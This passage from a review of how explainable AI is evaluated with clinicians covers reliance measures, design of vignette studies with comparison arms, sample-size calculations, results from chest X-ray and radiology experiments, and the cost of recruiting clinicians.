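In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54%. They also note that the measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and that a small change produces a huge score when the two are close. A doctor who goes from 60% to 66% after seeing 62% scores 3, having moved three times the distance to the advice. Many researchers force such values into the range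 from 0 to 1, which can distort the average. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) instead left out cases where a clinician's first estimate of a fetus's age was within a week of the model's.

A larger problem is that a high weight of advice is good only if the advice is better than the clinician's first estimate. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also check whether the model's estimate or the clinician's first estimate was closer to the truth. If the model's was closer, the clinician should have moved towards it, and otherwise should not have. By this test, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images when clinicians saw only the model's estimate and 69.2% when they also saw explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

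### Do clinicians know what influences them?

Much of this measurement would be unnecessary if clinicians could accurately report how an explanation affected them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether 86 intensive care doctors could do this. The doctors read the records of patients with sepsis on a computer and chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

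Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, the doctor saw only the patient's record. Each of the other three added one kind of information: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, a model's suggested doses, or those suggestions with the five features that best matched the patient to a group the model had learned. Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how much each kind of information shifted the dose.

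The model's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85. For the vasopressor, the shifts were equal to two decimal places. The explanation therefore had no detectable additional effect on the doses. Trainees rated the explanation's usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations with clinicians.

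The result is good evidence that a rating can't replace a measure of influence, but weaker evidence that the doctors were wrong about usefulness. A doctor who saw from the explanation that the model had relied on something irrelevant, and so rejected the dose, might fairly call the explanation useful, yet would count as not following it. Another might have found the explanation useful but would have chosen the model's dose anyway. These cases also have no agreed correct dose, so the experiment could not show whether any doctor's decisions improved.

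Nicolson and colleagues knew each fetus's age, so they could measure whether explanations reduced clinicians' errors. Among ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose errors shrank when explanations were added (a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). With ten people and many characteristics tested, this could be a fluke. Still, it compares ratings with the improvement they are meant to indicate, and it suggests that clinicians may have some sense of whether an explanation is helping them. It would be unwise to discard ratings altogether or to make them the main outcome.

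### Accuracy and time

Task accuracy is the most direct measure of U if researchers know the right answers. It was also the most common objective measure in the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and 16 of them used it.

Time matters too, since an explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the time per patient would be valuable. Software can record it easily, yet only 12 of the 82 healthcare studies measured speed. The intensive care doctors typically took 79 seconds per case with the model's suggestion and 83 with the explanation, and the clinicians estimating fetal age took 17.2 and 19.6 seconds per image, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Such figures are hard to interpret on their own. Doctors may spend no extra time on an explanation because it is easy to absorb or because they don't read it, and a faster decision may be careless.

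A single accuracy total can also hide a change in how people use a model's advice. Suppose users answer 100 yes-or-no cases with a model that is right in 70. Without explanations, they accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%. Because each case has only two possible answers, users who reject wrong advice get the case right. The table shows the results for this model and for one that is right in 90 cases.

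| | Model right in 70: no explanations | Model right in 70: explanations | Model right in 90: no explanations | Model right in 90: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 56 | 63 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| **Correct decisions** | **71** | **72** | **77** | **84** |
| Wrong advice accepted | 15 | 21 | 5 | 7 |

With the weaker model, explanations add one correct decision and six accepted mistakes. With the better model, they add seven correct decisions and only two accepted mistakes, although the users respond to advice in exactly the same way. If the model is right in a share p of cases, the gain in accuracy is

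U = 0.10p − 0.20(1 − p) = 0.30p − 0.20

which is negative whenever the model is right less than two-thirds of the time.

Explanations made users accept both right and wrong advice more often, as they did for the lay people in the dermatology experiment. Users still accepted right advice more often than wrong advice, but explanations reduced the difference from 30 percentage points to 20. With the better model, users would have scored 90 by accepting all its advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that it is naive to regard people as overseeing a model when explanations have only made them trust it blindly.

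*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on advice from a model that combines several kinds of data, found a milder version of this invented case. Explanations raised the share of cases with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

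A study should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. A hospital could then estimate the likely effect from its own model's error rate, although users might be warier of a model that errs more often. It could also weight each type of error by the harm it causes. If accepting wrong advice means sending a patient with sepsis home, and rejecting right advice means an unnecessary blood test, one extra correct decision in 100 hardly makes up for six more accepted mistakes.

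### What counts as appropriate reliance?

Acceptance rates still mix two kinds of user, those whom the advice persuaded and those who would have given the same answer anyway. To separate them, 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis asked for an answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also uses:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the model's right one / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

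relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

If a doctor starts out wrong in 20 cases where the model is right and switches to the model's answer in 12, her relative AI reliance is 0.6. If she starts out right in 10 cases where the model is wrong and keeps her answer in 7, her relative self-reliance is 0.7. The dermatology experiment should have reported this second rate instead of its "deferential" label. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, and wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%.

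Under all these measures, reliance is appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that nobody can follow this rule, because users don't know in advance which advice is right. They can only judge how likely it is to be right, and a sensible judgement will sometimes turn out badly. Guo and colleagues instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best use of it.

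For example, suppose a doctor and a model disagree in 40 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and both are right in 55 of the other 60. In 10 of the disagreements the patient has just had a seizure, and the doctor is right in 8 of those. The model is right in the remaining 30. The model alone would score 87 and the doctor alone 63. An ideal decision-maker would trust the doctor in the seizure cases and the model in the rest, and score 55 + 8 + 30 = 93. They would still break the usual rule twice, by rejecting the model's advice in the two seizure cases where it was right.

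If the real doctor follows the model in only 20 of the 40 disagreements and scores 77, she makes 16 fewer correct decisions than the ideal of 93. Following it in the best 20 cases would have given her 55 + 8 + 20 = 83, so she lost 10 of the 16 by following the model too rarely and 6 by following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the most that combining doctor and model could add to the better of the two alone, which here is 93 − 87 = 6.

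The two losses call for different remedies. A doctor who follows the model too rarely may only need to know how accurate it is, while one who follows it in the wrong cases may need a better display, more reason to think each case through, or an explanation. The method requires researchers to estimate what an ideal user could have achieved, which is difficult with only a few dozen cases.

Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation would not change the ideal decision-maker's choices, because it derives from the patient's data and the model's output, which this decision-maker already has and uses perfectly. An explanation can help real people only by improving how they use information they already have. If it raises accuracy merely by making doctors follow the model more often, a sentence stating the model's accuracy might have done the same.

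## How is a study with clinicians designed?

To measure U, researchers give clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation and try to keep everything else the same. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: a model's advice alone, with a saliency map, with a natural language explanation, and with both. The study is larger and more careful than most, but it leaves gaps that other researchers have tried to fill.

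### The task and the participants

For each case, the participant saw an X-ray, some information about the patient and one finding that the model suggested, such as pneumonia. The participant then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. This is a vignette study, an experiment in which clinicians judge written or imaged cases outside live care. A real X-ray report covers everything visible on the image, but a question about one finding is much easier to score.

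Kayser and colleagues wanted participants who knew enough to disagree with the model but could still use its help. They recruited people who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, and checked their skill with a three-image quiz. The results therefore apply better to a ward doctor reading an X-ray at night than to a radiology department.

The task must also be one where an explanation could change what clinicians decide to do. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, asked 16 clinicians about ten trauma patients who might develop a blood-clotting disorder. After seeing the model's prediction, with or without an explanation, the clinicians planned the same next steps as before. Emergency teams take much the same steps for any badly injured patient, so even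 an excellent explanation might have had no measurable effect on treatment.

Some researchers design studies that are closer to real work. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight professional sleep scorers do their usual job of marking brief disturbances in sleep recordings, with about twelve hours of recordings per person. Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms*, planned a study within the daily routine of Brazilian clinics, using a model that flags unreadable heart recordings. The intended users are the technicians who make the recordings, because they can repeat a bad one before the patient goes home.

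### The comparison arms

A full design compares three conditions, called arms: clinicians working without advice, with advice alone, and with advice and an explanation. U is the result with advice and an explanation minus the result with advice alone.

A study of 35 neurosurgeons shows why a prediction-only arm matters. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that they read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time without advice, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. Without the prediction-only arm, the researchers would have reported that "explainable AI" raised accuracy by 6.0 points. The prediction accounted for 5.2 of those points, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be chance.

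Many studies leave out the arm that shows clinicians the prediction without an explanation. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted outcomes for lung cancer patients, first unaided and then with a model's prediction and SHAP values. Their accuracy in predicting whether the disease would come under control rose from 57% to 65%. As in the pilot on heart attack risk, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the explanations rather than the prediction.

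Kayser and colleagues have the middle arm but no unaided one, so they can estimate U but can't tell whether the advice was worth showing. An unaided arm need not be expensive. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) withheld the advice on one randomly chosen case for most of their 228 critical care physicians, which gave them 225 unaided decisions. They compared ways of wording advice and did not test explanations, but the same method would work for both.

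A fourth arm can test whether the content of an explanation matters. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses in the three standard arms. Researchers could add an arm to such a study that pairs each patient with an explanation taken from another patient. If these shuffled explanations change decisions as much as real ones, clinicians are reacting to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. Another useful control would present the advice with a single sentence about the model's accuracy.

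### The same clinicians or different ones

In a within-participant study, every clinician works in every arm, so a skilled reader raises the average of all the arms equally and the comparison stays fair. In a between-participant study, each clinician works in only one arm, as in the dermatology experiments. Nothing carries over from one display to the next, but chance may put the better readers in one group, so the researchers need many more people.

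Clinicians in a within-participant study should preferably not see the same case twice, because they might remember it. Kyrimi and colleagues split their ten patients into two sets of similar difficulty. One group of clinicians saw the first set with the prediction alone and the second with an explanation, and another group of similar expertise saw the sets with the conditions swapped. Kayser and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. Each participant saw 80 different images, and the researchers varied which of four displays went with each image, so that every image appeared equally often with each display.

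A study can also use a mixed design. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, two groups of clinicians diagnosed genetic conditions from photographs of faces. Everyone first answered unaided. One group then saw the model's prediction, and the other saw the prediction with a saliency map and scores for each region of the face. Researchers can use the unaided answers to check whether one group was better to begin with and to compare how much each group improved.

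### Choosing the cases and the wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues' model gave wrong advice on 24 of the 80 images (30%). They chose this share to include enough errors to study without making the model look useless. Each participant therefore saw about six wrong suggestions with each display, and the whole group gave roughly 510 answers to wrong suggestions per display.

Kyrimi and colleagues used only patients for whom the model was right, so their study could show whether an explanation makes clinicians more willing to accept good advice. It could not show whether an explanation helps them notice bad advice, which is the main safety argument for providing explanations.

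Researchers need to give the quality of the explanations the same attention. In the X-ray study, three experienced radiologists assessed 160 cases and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. This rating does not measure faithfulness. The researchers then picked 80 cases whose explanations covered the range from poor to good as evenly as possible.

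The difficulty of the cases can determine whether a model's advice is better than the clinicians' own decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues first tested their sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients, and its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. This advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. They then used six complex cases in their experiment. Always following the model in these cases would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time, while unaided physicians made the best choice 47.1% of the time. With routine patients, the same model might have outperformed the physicians, and a display that encouraged them to follow it would have seemed helpful.

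### Reference diagnoses

To score clinicians' answers, researchers need to know the correct ones. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used photographs of moles and melanomas that a biopsy had confirmed. Chest X-rays seldom have such confirmation, so Kayser and colleagues took the majority view of their three radiologists. The radiologists often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of them, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.45 and 0.50, even after the researchers had excluded images where one radiologist rated a finding "definitely present" and another "not present".

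Errors in the reference make real differences look smaller. If the reference is wrong in a share e of yes-or-no cases, and these errors have nothing to do with the participants' answers, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

With e = 0.1, a true difference of 10 points between two displays would appear as 8.

A worse problem arises when the reference comes from the people whose labels trained the model. The model has learned their habits, including their mistakes, so clinicians who follow it will seem more accurate than they are. Kraft and colleagues therefore scored their participants twice, once against the clinical standard used to train the model and once against a consensus of several annotators. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) describes a joint X-ray study that uses an independent radiologist reference for the same purpose.

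Treatment decisions, such as choosing fluid and vasopressor doses, may have no single right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues had five sepsis experts score every possible treatment for each case before recruitment began, so the scores could not depend on what the participants later chose.

### Order effects

During a study, participants get used to the task, learn how good the model is and grow tired. If they all see the displays in the same order, the effects of these changes get mixed up with the effect of the explanation.

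Chanda and colleagues had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images with the model's advice. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists diagnosed the same images with the advice and an explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that physicians rarely remember medical images they have seen before. But the dermatologists had also practised the task and the software, and that practice may explain some of the 2.8-point gain. If half of them had started with the explanations, practice would have improved accuracy equally with and without explanations.

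The X-ray study randomized the order of the displays for each participant, with three-minute breaks between them. The researchers also told participants that each display came from a different AI model, although the same classifier produced all the advice. Otherwise, a participant misled by one display might have distrusted the next. The random order was needed because participants got faster as they went on and slowed down whenever a new display began.

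The order of steps within a case also matters. In *Ground Truth Bias*, participants with AI support gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating before they saw the model's prediction and heatmap, then gave a final answer. Kayser and colleagues asked for only one answer after the advice, so they can't calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. However, giving a first answer may protect people from wrong advice, as it seemed to do among the physicians in the dermatology experiment. If doctors in a hospital will see the advice straight away, a study that asks for a first answer may make the tool look safer than it is.

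Lucic and colleagues could not assign individual technicians to different displays, so they planned to assign whole clinics. Each of six clinics would use two of the three standard arms and switch halfway through. Two clinics would use each of the three possible pairs, in opposite orders. The design's weakness is that its result depends on only six clinics, no matter how many patients they see, so an unusual month at one clinic could affect the result more than the explanation does.

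### Preregistration and analysis

A study like Kayser's gives researchers many chances to find a difference. Four displays make six pairs, and researchers can compare each pair for right and wrong advice and for better and worse explanations, which gives 24 comparisons. Even if the displays made no difference, about one comparison would probably reach the 5% level of significance (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). Researchers can limit this problem by preregistering the study, which means publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Readers can then tell which tests were planned and which were added afterwards. Kayser and colleagues preregistered their study, as did Sivaraman and colleagues.

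The analysis has to account for who gave each answer. The 85 participants gave 6,800 answers, but these are not independent, because each person gave 80 and each image received 85. Kyrimi and colleagues compared answers using a test that treats every pair as independent, although their 80 pairs came from only 16 clinicians. Such a test can make a result look more certain than it is.

Kayser and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which separates the effects under study from differences between people and between images. The model estimates the chance that a particular participant is right about a particular image. It starts from an overall average and adjusts it for the fixed effects: the display, whether the advice was right, how correct the explanation was, and combinations of these. The combinations allow for a text explanation that helps when the advice is right and does harm when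 it is wrong. The model also adjusts for each participant's skill and each image's difficulty. These adjustments are the random effects, which the model assumes follow a bell curve centered on zero.

The researchers made all the adjustments on the log-odds scale, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 1. They then converted the results back into percentages for each display and tested the differences.

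### Results of the X-ray study

Across all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays, but participants had clear preferences and took longer when there was more to read.

| Display | Average preference rank (1 is best) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 2.98 | 36.0 |
| Advice and saliency map | 3.11 | 39.6 |
| Advice and text | 1.85 | 42.8 |
| Advice, text and saliency map | 2.05 | 43.1 |

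Participants liked text explanations best, but when the advice was wrong, they were less accurate with text alone than with either of the other kinds of explanation. Their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower than with text and a saliency map, and 6.2 points lower than with a saliency map alone. Neither figure is U, because neither compares an explanation with the advice alone. The closest result to U is that participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively correct text than when it came with no explanation. For example, the model might wrongly suggest bleeding in the lungs while the text accurately described features that would fit bleeding.

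When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, text also made participants more likely to follow the advice, and they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a saliency map. Overall, participants agreed with the model 67.3% of the time with text alone and 63.8% on average with the other displays. The new doctors in the invented hospital behaved the same way.

Text and a saliency map together worked best when a good explanation came with correct advice or a poor explanation came with wrong advice. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than with the advice alone. A doctor can't choose to see only such cases, because the researchers identified them afterwards from the radiologists' ratings. But the result gives developers a reason to work on explanations that look wrong when the model is wrong.

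Kayser and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms among significant results by requiring stronger evidence when there are many comparisons. Some effects lost significance, but the benefit of the combined display in matched cases remained significant. The warning about text is more believable because the lay people in the dermatology experiment erred in the same direction.

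### How many clinicians, and how many cases?

Before recruiting, researchers should work out how many people they need. The answer depends on the standardised effect d, which for two separate groups is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. For two groups of equal size, a common rule is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

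The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, so the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five.

For an effect size d of 0.26, taken from the study of sonographers estimating fetal age, the rule gives 15.7 / 0.0676, or about 232 people per group. Two groups would need 464 clinicians, and a third, unaided group would bring the total to 696. Because the rule divides by d squared, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

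If the same clinicians work in both arms, the rule becomes 7.85 / d² people in total, where d is now the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. Chanda and colleagues report an effect of 0.29, for which the rule gives about 93 dermatologists. They had 76 and had made no formal sample-size calculation. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* tested explanations of eye scans with six ophthalmologists, also without such a calculation, and three of the six were authors of the paper.

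A study can use fewer clinicians if each one reads more cases. In Kayser and colleagues' model, the variance between participants is 0.059 on the log-odds scale. For people who are right about 70% of the time, this corresponds to a standard deviation in skill of about 5 percentage points. A score on 20 images also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, since √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10. Together these give a standard deviation of about 11.4 points, so an explanation that raises accuracy by 3 points has a standardised effect of 3 / 11.4 ≈ 0.26. If each person reads 80 images in the same arm, the chance variation falls to about 5 points and the standardised effect rises to about 0.41. A study with two separate groups would then need about 90 people in each instead of about 230.

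More cases also make the results apply more widely. The variance between images was 0.295, five times the variance between participants. If a typical participant is right 70% of the time on an average image, accuracy would fall to about 58% on an image one standard deviation harder, but only to about 65% for a participant one standard deviation weaker on the average image. When estimating accuracy for new doctors reading new X-rays, the sample of images contributes a variance of 0.295 / 80 ≈ 0.0037, compared with 0.059 / 85 ≈ 0.0007 from the sample of participants. Doubling the number of images would therefore reduce the variance of the estimate by about five times as much as doubling the number of participants.

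This calculation, however, is about accuracy itself. When the researchers compare displays, differences in difficulty largely cancel because every image appeared with every display. But the effect of an explanation can also vary between images, since a text may help with one and mislead on the next. This variation does not cancel, and Kayser's model accounts for it only through the radiologists' ratings. The findings about wrong advice come from 24 images, and another 24 might have given a noticeably different figure, which is a reason to use more images even in a study with hundreds of participants.

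Fatigue limits how many cases each clinician can read. In a pilot study, Chanda and colleagues found that fatigue increased beyond 20 images. They divided 48 images among three groups, so each dermatologist saw 16.

Kayser's design was too complicated for a short formula to give the sample size. The researchers instead ran four pilot studies, used the results to simulate the full experiment, and found that it would need 80 participants to detect the effects they expected.

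### A newer design with an unaided arm

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, filled the main gap in the X-ray study. In a preregistered experiment, they randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to one of four arms: no advice, a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4, already an old model when the experiment took place in late 2025, generated all the advice. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from scans and a short description, and typed a diagnosis as free text instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a suggestion.

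The researchers can use the unaided arm to divide up the total gain. Radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. The diagnosis alone accounts for 5.0 of these points and the reasoning for the other 7.2. This 7.2 is an estimate of U, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 14.2.

Each group was small, with 23 to 30 radiologists. By the rule above, two groups of 24 have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.8 or larger, which is three times the size of the sonographers' effect. When a study this small finds a significant result, its estimate of the effect is likely to be too high.

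The advice also differed between the arms. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its diagnoses, and it was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. If right advice on that one extra case raised the radiologists' accuracy on it from, say, 30% to 90%, that alone would add 3 points to their average. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the advice, and accuracy was still higher with the reasoning. But when they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and the explanation were equally correct in every arm, they found no significant effect. This smaller comparison leaves out the cases in which the displays differed most, so it doesn't show that the reasoning was useless. It remains unclear how much of the 7.2 points came from better explanations and how much from better diagnoses.

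Kayser and colleagues avoided this problem by taking all their advice from one classifier. Researchers who test language models could similarly fix one diagnosis for each case and ask the model for several kinds of explanation of it. If they also included an unaided arm, they could measure the value of the advice separately from that of the explanation.

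## Why are studies with clinicians rare, and what do they cost?

Most researchers who propose or apply an explanation method do not test it with users. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of them mentioned an evaluation with people in the title or abstract. They read those 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found some kind of human study in 128 of the rest, or 0.7% of the 18,254. This count includes every field and every kind of participant, so studies with clinicians make up an even smaller share.

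The true figure is probably well above 0.7%, because the researchers assumed that every paper outside the 253 had no human study, without reading it. A paper could be among the 253 only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "experiment" or "feedback". The search terms did not include "user study", "clinicians" or "participants". The search would therefore have missed the chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, one of the larger clinician studies in the field, because its abstract describes "a large-scale user study with 85 healthcare practitioners" and uses none of the accepted phrases.

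Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but the error could be larger. A survey they cite, by Nauta and colleagues, found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included an evaluation with users, which is nearly thirty times 0.7%. The 18,254 papers also include some that use explanations for scientific discovery, where there may be no user whose decisions need testing. It seems safer to treat 0.7% as a lower limit, though even at one in five, most papers have no test with users.

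### Rarer and smaller in medicine

For their review, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues read 274 papers on healthcare applications closely and kept 82. They rejected 84 because there was no user study and 39 because the study did not evaluate the explanation itself. They rejected another 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge, as when people without medical training judged predictions of breast cancer. They rejected the remaining 51 for other reasons, such as missing details or a simulated model.

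Of the 274 medical papers, 84 (31%) had no user study, but the share among all medical papers that present explanations must be much higher. The reviewers had searched for terms such as "user" and "evaluation", and had already discarded thousands of papers whose titles and abstracts did not suggest a test with people. The 82 papers that remained include studies with patients, so not all of them tested clinicians.

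When researchers do recruit clinicians, they usually recruit few. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies, and their typical sample was below 25. The survey included only papers from highly ranked conferences and journals, so low standards at obscure journals don't explain the small samples. By the sample-size rule for clinicians who work in both arms, 25 people are enough to detect a standardised effect of about 0.56, which is about twice the effect among the dermatologists who diagnosed moles.

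*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) found even smaller numbers in 42 papers published between 2018 and 2023. At least 25 had ten participants or fewer, and at least 13 showed each participant no more than ten cases. In 24 of the 42, participants gave opinions on the explanations but made no decisions about patients, so these studies could not measure U. None of the 42 was preregistered.

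### What the X-ray study paid its participants

Published studies seldom give enough detail to work out what they cost. Of the 42 papers that Babakov and colleagues read, 38 do not mention payment. In two the clinicians were volunteers, in one they became co-authors, and only one gives the amount paid. Co-authorship saves money, but it gives the participants a reason to want the explanation to succeed.

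Kayser and colleagues report more than most, so their study can serve as the basis for a budget. They advertised through mailing lists and professional networks, mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania, and 223 people filled in a form that contained the three-image quiz and questions about their experience. The researchers needed about 80 participants, sent extra invitations in case some dropped out, and ended up with 85, or one for every 2.6 people screened.

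Each participant received a voucher worth $38 for a one-hour study. To keep people attentive through 80 images, the researchers doubled the payment for the most accurate fifth, which is 17 people. The payments therefore came to

85 × $38 + 17 × $38 = $3,230 + $646 = $3,876

or about 57 cents for each of the 6,800 answers.

The one-hour estimate was probably low. Participants averaged about 40 seconds per image, so 80 images took 54 minutes. Three compulsory breaks added nine minutes, and participants also had to read instructions and complete a final questionnaire. They seem to have had motives besides the voucher, since they accepted this rate of pay and about 60 of them agreed to be named in the paper's acknowledgements.

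### Specialists and crowd workers

The $38 an hour went to medical students and doctors who were not specialist radiologists. A study of a tool for specialists would have to compete with specialist salaries. NHS Employers' *Pay and Conditions Circular (M&D) 1/2026R* (2026) sets the basic pay of a consultant, the senior grade of hospital doctor in England, at £113,565 to £150,569 a year from April 2026. That is £55 to £72 an hour over a working year of 2,080 hours, the figure American statisticians use. American specialists earn far more. Cardiologists averaged $454,940, or about $219 an hour, in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). For radiologists, Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologist pay by state* gives a national average of $173 an hour.

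Online volunteers cost much less. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) paid 12 people £3 each to judge explanations for about 20 minutes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) recruited 320 people in eight groups of 40 and paid them $5 each, also for about 20 minutes. The payments totalled $1,600, less than half of what Kayser and colleagues paid 85 participants.

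The table shows what 85 hours of each group's time would cost at these rates, excluding bonuses and recruitment websites' fees.

| Participants | Rate per hour | 85 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, paid in pounds | £9 | £765 |
| Online volunteers, paid in dollars | $15 | $1,275 |
| Students and doctors in the X-ray study | $38 | $3,230 |
| Consultants in England, basic pay | £55 to £72 | £4,600 to £6,200 |
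| Radiologists in the United States | $173 | $14,700 |
| Cardiologists in the United States | $219 | $18,600 |

An hour of an American radiologist's time costs between eleven and twelve times as much as an American-paid volunteer's. These figures are based on wages, and a study fee can be higher or lower. A doctor who gives up a free evening may want more than the normal rate, while one who is curious about AI may accept a small voucher.

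### A fuller budget

Besides paying participants, researchers have to prepare the study. Before the X-ray study began, the three radiologists made four judgements on each of 160 cases, one on the model's finding and three on its explanations. The researchers used only half of these cases. They also ran four pilot studies, built a website for the experiment and obtained ethics approval.

The next table gives rough costs for this work. The first two rows use the figures Kayser and colleagues report. The other rows are based on assumptions: 40 pilot participants at the same rate, three minutes per case for each radiologist at the American wage, and six months of one researcher's time at $8,000 a month.

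| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | 85 × $38 | $3,230 |
| Bonuses | 17 × $38 | $646 |
| Pilot participants | 40 × $38 | $1,520 |
| Radiologists' ratings | 3 × 160 × 3 minutes = 24 hours, at $173 | $4,152 |
| Design, software, ethics application, recruitment and analysis | 6 × $8,000 | $48,000 |
| **Total** | | **$57,548** |

On these assumptions, the 85 participants account for about 7% of the total cost. The three radiologists who prepared the cases cost slightly more than all 85 together. If the participants and pilot volunteers had also been radiologists, paid $173 an hour with the same bonus scheme, the total would have been about $76,700, or a third more. These proportions depend heavily on the researcher's time. If the researcher needed only two months, the total would be about $25,500 with the original participants and $44,700 with radiologists, or 75% more.

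A study with lay people would also take much of that time, because someone still has to choose the cases, build the website, apply for ethics approval and analyse the answers. Replacing clinicians with online volunteers therefore cuts the total budget by a much smaller percentage than it cuts hourly pay. Kayser and colleagues have made their software public, which could save the next team more money than cheaper participants would.

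A budget of this size is a serious obstacle for a doctoral student with no research grant. Companies that sell diagnostic tools to hospitals, and projects that have already paid for a large dataset and months of computing, have less of an excuse for not running a study with clinicians.

Cost also can't be the whole reason user studies are rare. Suh and colleagues searched beyond medicine and counted studies with students and lay people too. If the price of specialists were the main problem, researchers in other fields would routinely run the $1,600 kind of study. Many seem to think they don't need one. Among the 109 papers that mentioned human evaluation but contained none, some presented their method as explainable by design. Others compared its output with labels people had written earlier, or treated short explanations in plain language as obviously clear. A few teams had developed their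 models with help from experts and apparently considered that enough. Suh and colleagues point out that experts can be far too confident that they understand a method they helped design.

They also hold reviewers partly responsible, since reviewers could refuse to accept claims of explainability without evidence. If journals required a user study for such claims, more researchers would include one in their grant applications. At present, a team that spends six months on a study may get a less impressive result than a team that skips it. Babakov and colleagues found that 15 of the 28 studies without a statistical test reported a clearly positive effect, compared with 6 of the 13 that had one. There are too few studies to conclude that testing makes results less favourable, but authors were able to publish positive conclusions without it.

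### Too few people and too little time

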